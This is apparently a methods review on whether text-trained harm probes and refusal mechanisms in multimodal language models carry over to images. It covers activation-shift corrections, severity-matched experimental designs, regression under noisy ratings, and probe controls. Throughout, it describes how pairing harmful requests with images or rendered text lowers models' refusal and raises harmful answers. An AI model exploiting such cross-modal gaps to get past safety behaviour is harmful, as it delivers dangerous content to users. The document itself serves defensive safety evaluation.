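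Suppose a model refuses anything with a harm score above 1. Harmful texts score 2, benign images score −1, and harmful images correctly score 0.8 because they are milder than the texts. If the correction adds 0.5 to every score, harmful images rise to 1.3 and the model refuses them, while benign images rise only to −0.5 and the model still answers them. The recovery is selective even though the model had represented the images correctly. So a selective recovery shows that some harm information was present, but it doesn't show that modality caused the gap between image and text scores.

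A better test would estimate drift from benign pairs alone, or from the same text with and without a blank image, so that k is zero. If subtracting that estimate works equally well, milder images can't explain the recovery.

Liu and colleagues (2024) did something similar with openly harmful questions paired with harmless images. They estimated the shift by comparing the questions alone with the same questions plus a meaningless image, then subtracted it. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, subtracting one shift vector for the whole dataset reduced unsafe answers from 61.5% to 5.4%, and using a separate vector for each input reduced them to 3.2%. A vector estimated on this dataset also reduced unsafe answers on another set of harmful prompts, from 21.5% to 6.1%.

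The full harmful question was present before and after the correction, so missing content can't explain why the model became unsafe or why it recovered. This is the clearest evidence of displacement in these studies. But the harm was in the text, and the image only interfered with how the model handled it, so a model could recover completely on this test and still miss harm shown in an image, such as a bomb in a photograph.

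### Why benign inputs are the needed control

If an intervention makes a model refuse more harmful images, that alone is weak evidence that the model detects the harm, because some interventions make a model refuse everything. In *MMAligner*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used text inputs to find a refusal boundary in four models, then pushed the activations of image inputs across it. The models then refused even benign requests. This shows that the refusal mechanism still works when an image is present, but not that the models had detected any harm in the images.

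Guo and colleagues' baseline has the same problem. With the refusal direction added to every input, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B answered 3.5% of harmful image requests, down from 82.1%. That is far better than ReGap on this measure, but accuracy on MMMU-Pro, a test of visual reasoning, also fell from 25.0% to 9.2%.

ReGap's small initial correction identified 91% to 100% of harmful image requests, with false alarms on at most 1.4% of benign ones. However, the two classes came from different datasets. Guo and colleagues converted the benign requests into the same formats as the harmful ones, which removes the most obvious difference, but ordinary questions are still a much easier control than harmless questions about knives, medicines or locks. The best controls would use the same kinds of picture and request as the harmful inputs, and the results would include refusals as well as accuracy.

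*Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* shows that the choice of direction matters. It compares two directions in Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-12B, with ordinary questions about images as the control. The first, from benign inputs to harmful text, pushed both risky and benign inputs towards refusal. The second ran from risky image requests that the models answered to harmful text that they refused. It was more selective, and at some layers it affected risky inputs more than benign ones. This again suggests that the models retain information about the risk. But the second direction combines a change from images to text with a change from mild to explicit wording, so the result doesn't establish whether the image format or the mild wording had hidden the risk.

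*MMAligner* tries to rule out weak content more directly. Its two language-model judges agreed that at least 97% of the unsafe image requests had the same intent as their text versions. When models answered such requests, 83% to 98% of the replies at least partly addressed the harmful intent, which is good evidence that the models usually understood what the user wanted. The judges' agreement is less useful here, because two requests can have the same intent but differ greatly in explicitness.

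Other work suggests that the loss is real in some layers. *Security Tensors as a Cross-Modal Bridge* (2025) compared pairs of benign inputs with pairs of one benign and one malicious input. For text, the two kinds of pair diverged in middle layers known as safety layers (layers 9 to 20), but for malicious images they showed no significant divergence there. If the comparison used whole activations, it could have missed a small harm component that a probe would find. The information could also appear in later layers. Li and colleagues argue that the safety mechanism responds to the text and not the image, because models largely ignore a harmful picture when the question is benign. But a model can recognise a harmful picture and still answer a harmless question about it, so this behaviour doesn't show that harm information is missing from its activations.

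### Which way do images shift?

Zou and colleagues found that images move activations towards "safe", but D'Incà and colleagues found that images point towards refusal. Anyone correcting a probe needs to know which is true for their model, because a correction in the wrong direction would make the scores worse.

Part of the conflict may come from different baselines. Zou and colleagues compared each image input with its text version. D'Incà and colleagues measured the cosine between an image's activation and the refusal direction, which compares the image with the origin. Suppose refused texts have a projection of 12 on the refusal direction, accepted texts 8, unsafe images 9 and safe images 7. Every projection is positive, so all the images seem to point towards refusal. But both kinds of image fall on the safe side of 10, the midpoint between the two kinds of text. Both findings would be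 correct in this example.

The models also differ. Zou and colleagues used LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, while D'Incà and colleagues saw the strongest pull towards refusal in Gemma 3. The blank-canvas study by Zhang and colleagues found a similar split. A blank image made Qwen3-VL-8B refuse many more borderline requests and raised Gemma-3-12B's refusals by 7 points, but it made LLaVA-1.5-7B and Pixtral-12B give more harmful answers. The direction of the shift could therefore depend on the model.

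A model's age doesn't reliably predict which way it will shift, though. *MMAligner* found most unsafe image inputs on the safe side of the text boundary in Qwen2.5-VL, Llama-3.2-Vision and two versions of LLaVA. ShiftDC also reduced harmful answers in all three newer models that Guo and colleagues tested. Since ShiftDC gives each input the refusal score of its text version, this reduction suggests that the images had lowered the inputs' refusal scores. Some of the reduction could come from damaged replies instead, especially in Qwen3-Omni, whose accuracy on MMMU-Pro fell from 50.0% to 40.4%.

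The apparent conflict may also come from how each direction was built. Zou and colleagues compared harmful with benign text, including captions, and didn't use the model's replies to sort them. D'Incà and colleagues kept only harmful prompts that the model refused and ordinary prompts that it answered. An image could raise a refusal score and lower a harmfulness score in the same model, and these results would seem to conflict if both directions were called "safety".

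The choice of data could matter as much. Zou et al. and *MMAligner* both used MM-SafetyBench, which pairs mild questions with harmful images. The images may therefore score lower partly because a caption or written request states the harm more openly. D'Incà et al. gave every ViSU image the same captioning instruction and had no matched text to compare the images with.

To separate these causes, researchers could compute both text directions in Gemma 3 and LLaVA-1.5 at the same token and layer, then score the same texts with and without a plain coloured image. They would measure every score from the midpoint between the two classes of text. The coloured image has no content, so any change in score would come from the presence of an image. If the sign of that change differed between the models, the model would be a cause, and if it differed between the two directions within one model, the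 choice of direction would be a cause. If the sign was the same in all four cases, the likely explanation would be the datasets or the different zero points. Running the two image collections through the same models would then show whether harmful pictures move the scores further than the plain image does.

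## A design that separates modality from explicitness

An experiment can separate the effects of modality and explicitness if it adds mild text and explicit pictures to the usual explicit text and mild pictures. A small team could run this experiment on an open model with about 80 scenarios.

Published studies already contain parts of this design. Wang, Li and colleagues kept the words of a request and changed its modality, while *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* kept the image and changed the wording. Li and colleagues came closest to a fully crossed design. They tested 472 harmful intents under eight image conditions, including a blank image, a harmful picture and three styles of rendered text, and combined each with three types of question.

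With a neutral question, all ten models that Li and colleagues tested refused rendered harmful text more often than harmful pictures. InternVL3.5-8B, for example, refused 89.2% of the rendered text and 57.8% of the pictures. Li and colleagues think that reading the words in the image triggers the safety behaviour the models learned for text. This explanation is plausible, but the words may also be more explicit than the pictures, and the benchmark can't test this because it lacks mild and explicit versions of each picture. Li and colleagues also selected intents that models consistently refused as text, so refusal rates for other forms could fall much further than they could rise.

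### Eight forms of each scenario

The table shows one scenario in all eight forms.

| Form | Explicit | Mild |
|---|---|---|
| Typed text | "A man stabs his neighbour to death on the doorstep." | "A man stands at his neighbour's door with a knife." |
| Rendered text | The same sentence as an image | The same sentence as an image |
| Depicted image | A picture that raters say clearly shows the stabbing | A picture that raters say only hints at it |
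| Caption | A person's description of the explicit picture | A person's description of the mild picture |

Every form also needs a benign counterpart made in the same way. In this example, the man could hand his neighbour a parcel, with the same generator producing the picture and the same writer producing the caption. The typed texts and captions are each paired with a blank image, and the same neutral question follows every form, such as "List the steps of the activity given above."

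With two pictures at each level, a scenario has 12 harmful and 12 benign inputs, so 80 scenarios need 1,920 runs of the model. Rating the inputs takes much more work. Rendered text can share the rating of its typed version, which leaves 1,600 items to rate. With four raters per item, that makes 6,400 ratings. That number is feasible, since Giakoumoglou and colleagues collected 6,000 votes from eight people, but rejected pictures will add to it.

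The ratings are necessary even if images seem obviously milder than text. In *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), five people rated 100 pairs of generated images and matching texts on how well each would serve a harmful purpose. The images scored higher for all five purposes, with the largest gaps for fabricated evidence and simulated interfaces. For example, a forged bank statement is more useful to a fraudster than a description of one. In a test set full of forgeries, the images could therefore be more harmful than their texts, which would hide a real drop in probe score.

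A team without the time to build all this could start from MM-SafetyBench, which has four forms of each request. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) added a version with the whole instruction in an image. This version produced harmful answers an average of 11.6 percentage points more often than text alone. The team would still have to add mild typed text, captions, benign counterparts and ratings.

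### What each explanation predicts

The table shows what each of the six explanations for a low image score predicts, assuming that only that explanation applies and that there is plenty of data.

| Explanation | Accuracy at text threshold | AUROC | Image-to-image AUROC | Cosine of harm directions | Length ratio | Effect of a new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scores shift along the probe's direction | Falls | Unchanged | High | 1 | 1 | Full recovery |
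| The model encodes harm along another direction | Falls | Falls | High | Low | About 1 | Partial at best |
| The classes move closer together † | Falls | Falls | Falls | 1 | Below 1 | Partial at best |
| The images show less harm † | Falls | Falls | Falls | 1 | Below 1 | Partial at best |
| The model doesn't recognise the harm † | Falls | Falls | Falls | 1 | Below 1 | Partial at best |
| The picture leaves out the request † | Falls | Falls | Falls | 1 | Below 1 | Partial at best |

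The four explanations marked † make the same predictions for these six measures, so collecting more data on the measures will not separate the explanations, but other arms of the experiment can.

If each picture has one caption written by a person and another written by the model under test without seeing the question, comparing the two shows whether the picture doesn't depict the harm clearly or the model failed to recognize it.

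| Score of the person's caption | Score of the model's caption | Likely reason for a low image score |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | The picture shows little harm |
| High | Low | The model missed the harm |
| High | High | The model recognised the harm, but the probe can't read it from the image |

A person may describe a picture more explicitly than the picture warrants, so raters should score the captions for explicitness too. A model may also leave something it recognised out of its description, which would make its recognition look worse than it is.

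Researchers can measure the effect of a missing request by removing the question from the typed text. If the score barely changes, the missing request can't explain much of the gap in a test that shows pictures alone.

Text rendered as an image is exactly as explicit as the typed version, so it gives the most direct evidence that the harmful and benign classes have moved closer together. If the model can transcribe the images but the gap between harmful and benign scores is still smaller than for typed text with a blank image, presenting the text as an image has probably weakened the signal. This may not hold for photographs.

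### Regressing the score on rated severity

Even careful matching will leave some difference in explicitness. A regression can estimate how much of the gap it explains:

score = a + b·(severity − 3) + c·image + d·(severity − 3)·image + scenario effect

Severity is an item's average rating for explicit harm, from 1 for none to 5 for extreme. The variable "image" is 1 for images and 0 for text. The slope b is how much a text's score rises for each extra point of severity.

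The modality term c is the offset, or how far an image scores above or below a text when both have a severity of 3, the middle of the scale. The model subtracts 3 from severity because c would otherwise be the offset at a severity of 0, which no item can have. The interaction d measures any loss of sensitivity. If b is 1 and d is −0.4, an extra point of severity adds 1 to a text's score but only 0.6 to an image's.

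If images only sit lower along the probe's direction, c is negative and d is zero. If the classes have moved closer together, d is negative. If the images show less harm, both are zero, because their scores are as low as their ratings predict. Images that the model fails to recognise also make d negative, because they get low scores however severe they are. The regression should therefore be rerun without them.

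The scenario effect restricts the comparison to versions of the same scene. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) shows that an ordinary paired test is a special case of this kind of model. Rendered and depicted images should have separate regressions, because a single regression would average a test of reading with a test of recognising scenes.

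### How noisy ratings can reverse the result

In a hypothetical example, harmful texts have an average severity of 4.0 and an average probe score of 2.0. Harmful images have an average severity of 2.5 and an average score of 0.5. Among the texts, each point of severity adds 0.8 to the score, and for simplicity we assume the same slope for images.

The images are 1.5 points less severe, so severity explains 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 of the 1.5-point drop in score. The remaining 0.3 looks like an effect of modality.

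But this calculation assumes the ratings contain no random error. In a simple linear regression, such error multiplies the slope by the ratings' reliability, the share of their variance that reflects real differences between items, as *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation* explains. Random error barely affects the average severity of a large group, because the errors mostly cancel out. The slope is therefore too shallow while the 1.5-point difference in severity is about right, so the regression attributes too little of the drop to severity.

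If the reliability is 0.7, the corrected slope is 0.8 / 0.7 = 1.14. Severity then explains 1.71 points, more than the whole drop. The apparent modality effect therefore changes sign, with images scoring 0.21 higher than text of the same severity.

| Reliability of the ratings | Corrected slope | Drop explained by severity | Remaining modality effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.80 | 1.20 | −0.30 |
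| 0.9 | 0.89 | 1.33 | −0.17 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 1.14 | 1.71 | +0.21 |
| 0.6 | 1.33 | 2.00 | +0.50 |

A reliability of 0.8 is respectable by the standards of psychology, and here it is enough to remove the effect entirely.

*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) shows how easily this mistake happens. In its simulated data, ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths both rise on hot days but are otherwise unrelated. Controlling for the recorded temperature removes the correlation between them. Controlling instead for people's ratings of the heat, which have a reliability of 0.4, leaves a significant correlation in 92% of simulations with 120 observations each. Larger samples make this worse because they estimate the biased correlation more precisely. When the true reliability is unknown, Westfall and Yarkoni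 recommend repeating the analysis over a range of assumed values, as the table above does.

It is better to measure severity well in the first place. If four raters give a reliability of 0.7, eight similar raters would give about 0.82. Including mild texts also raises reliability, because they widen the range of severity. Suppose the explicit texts have a true variance of 0.7 and a noise variance of 0.3. Adding an equal number of mild texts that average 2 points lower raises the true variance to 1.7 and the reliability to 0.85, even if the raters are no more accurate.

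The reliability has to be calculated from the items used to estimate the slope. Reliability figures that include benign items are usually too high, since raters can easily tell a stabbing from a parcel delivery. Raters may also agree less about some categories, as Giakoumoglou and colleagues found for hate speech and stereotypes, so using one correction for all categories would probably be wrong.

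Benign inputs help check the correction. Benign images and texts are both rated near 1, so any difference between their scores is mostly an offset. In the example, benign images should score about 0.3 below benign texts if the ratings are perfect, and about 0.2 above them if the reliability is 0.7. The check assumes that the offset is the same at every severity.

Noise can also create a false loss of sensitivity if images are harder to rate than text. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* calls this differential measurement error. In *ShieldCLIP* (2026), automatic safety labels matched the majority of human annotators on 86% of captions and 81% of images, so anyone using such labels should expect different amounts of error in the two. Suppose the true slope is 1 for both, but the reliability is 0.8 for text and 0.6 for images. The measured slopes would be 0.8 and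 0.6, and sensitivity would appear to be a quarter lower for images even though it is the same for both.

Correcting for random noise does not remove a bias that all raters share. If every rater finds a sentence about a stabbing worse than an equally explicit picture of it, the ratings will be reliable but will not measure explicitness accurately.

### Pairs, repeated images and categories

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing two models by the difference between their scores on each question. The same method works for two versions of a scenario. With r for the correlation between text and image scores across scenarios, the standard error of the average difference is

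SE(difference) = √[SE(text)² + SE(image)² − 2r·SE(text)·SE(image)]

Suppose scores in both modalities have a standard deviation of 1 across 80 scenarios, and the correlation between a scenario's two scores is 0.6. The standard error of the difference in mean scores is 0.10 with pairing and 0.16 without it. Pairing requires no extra work because the design already produces matched versions.

Several pictures of one scenario are not independent, so treating them as independent makes the results look more precise than they are. Miller found that accounting for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test. Suppose there are 80 scenarios, and half the variance in the paired differences comes from the choice of picture. Averaging four pictures per scenario, instead of using one, would reduce the standard error from 0.10 to 0.08. Counting all 320 pictures as independent would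 incorrectly give 0.05. Adding scenarios usually reduces the standard error more than adding pictures of the same ones.

AUROC, cosines and length ratios have no such simple formula, so their intervals can be computed with a bootstrap, which repeats the analysis on random resamples of the data. Each resample should draw whole scenarios, with all their harmful and benign versions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) similarly resamples questions together with their paraphrases.

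Correcting for severity with a regression is a poor substitute for well-matched pairs because the correction adds its own uncertainty. If the slope has a standard error of 0.1 and the images are 1.5 points less severe than the texts, the correction alone has a standard error of 0.15. If they are only 0.2 points apart, that standard error falls to 0.02.

A modality effect that isn't statistically significant may still be large. To claim there is none, researchers should decide beforehand what size would matter, say 0.25 points, and show that the whole interval lies between −0.25 and 0.25. *A Calibrated Instrument* also tests its method on cases where the answer is known. In this design, comparing two sets of equally severe texts should give a difference near zero, and replacing a quarter of the harmful images with benign ones should reduce the length ratio by about a quarter.

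Scenarios should be spread evenly over the categories of harm. A sample from the top of a file sorted by category can miss most categories, as happened at first in the blank-canvas study by Zhang and colleagues. If the 80 scenarios are split over five categories, there are 16 in each, and the 95% interval for one category would be about ±0.4 points even with two pictures per scenario. Testing the five categories separately at the 5% level gives about a 23% chance of at least one false positive if the tests are independent. The category results should be reported, but a surprising result in one category should be confirmed on new data.

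### Control tasks and a held-out model

Unlike a text-trained probe, a probe trained on images can memorise those images. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how well a probe could do by memorising. They gave each word a random label and trained a second probe to predict those labels. A linear probe identified parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and learned the random labels with 71.2% accuracy. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The network's result on parts of speech is much weaker evidence about the model, because the network learned random labels almost as well. They call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the network.

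*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* uses a random-label control that is easy to adapt to images. It gives every state from the same position in a chain of reasoning the same random label, so a probe can succeed only by recognising the position. For images, every picture from the same generator or photo collection would get the same random label. If the control probe does well, the activations encode a picture's source, and a harm probe could use that information wherever sources differ in their share of harmful images.

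*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects that a good score on a control task may come from information in the representation rather than from a powerful probe. This objection matters less here, because the aim is to test whether the activations contain information about the source.

A similar control can test the split between training and test data. Researchers give each scenario a random label and keep all its versions on the same side of the split. The control probe should then score about 0.5. A much higher score suggests that versions of the same scenario are on both sides.

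The last safeguard is to repeat the test on a second model, preferably from another family, that played no part in developing it. The team fixes its pairs, exclusions, token position and rule for choosing a layer on the first model, then runs everything once on the second. Hua and colleagues, for example, chose a layer using almost identical pairs of benign and malicious prompts, so differences in topic and style had little influence. If the team tries several models and follows up the most striking one, it should say so. Zhang and colleagues label each of their tables as a main test, a replication, a search for a model or an exploratory follow-up, so readers can easily see when this has happened.

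### What to look for in a published transfer claim

- What the probe's training labels record (harm in the input or refusal by the model), and how the probe compares with a words-only baseline on benign text that sounds alarming.
- Several complete pairs, with the exact text that accompanies each image.
- Severity ratings for both halves of the pairs on one scale, with the number of raters and the reliability among harmful items.
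- A text baseline with a blank image attached.
- Benign images from the same sources as the harmful ones.
- The token position, the layer and the threshold, and whether the researchers chose them before they saw any image scores.
- Accuracy at the text threshold, AUROC, and the result of a probe trained on images, with the number of training images.
- Split-half ceilings for any cosine between text and image directions.
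- The share of images that the model described correctly, with separate results for the rest.
- The number of independent scenarios as well as the number of images, and intervals calculated over scenarios.
- The modality effect under several assumed reliabilities, if the analysis adjusts for severity.
- Results for each category of harm and for a model that played no part in designing the test.
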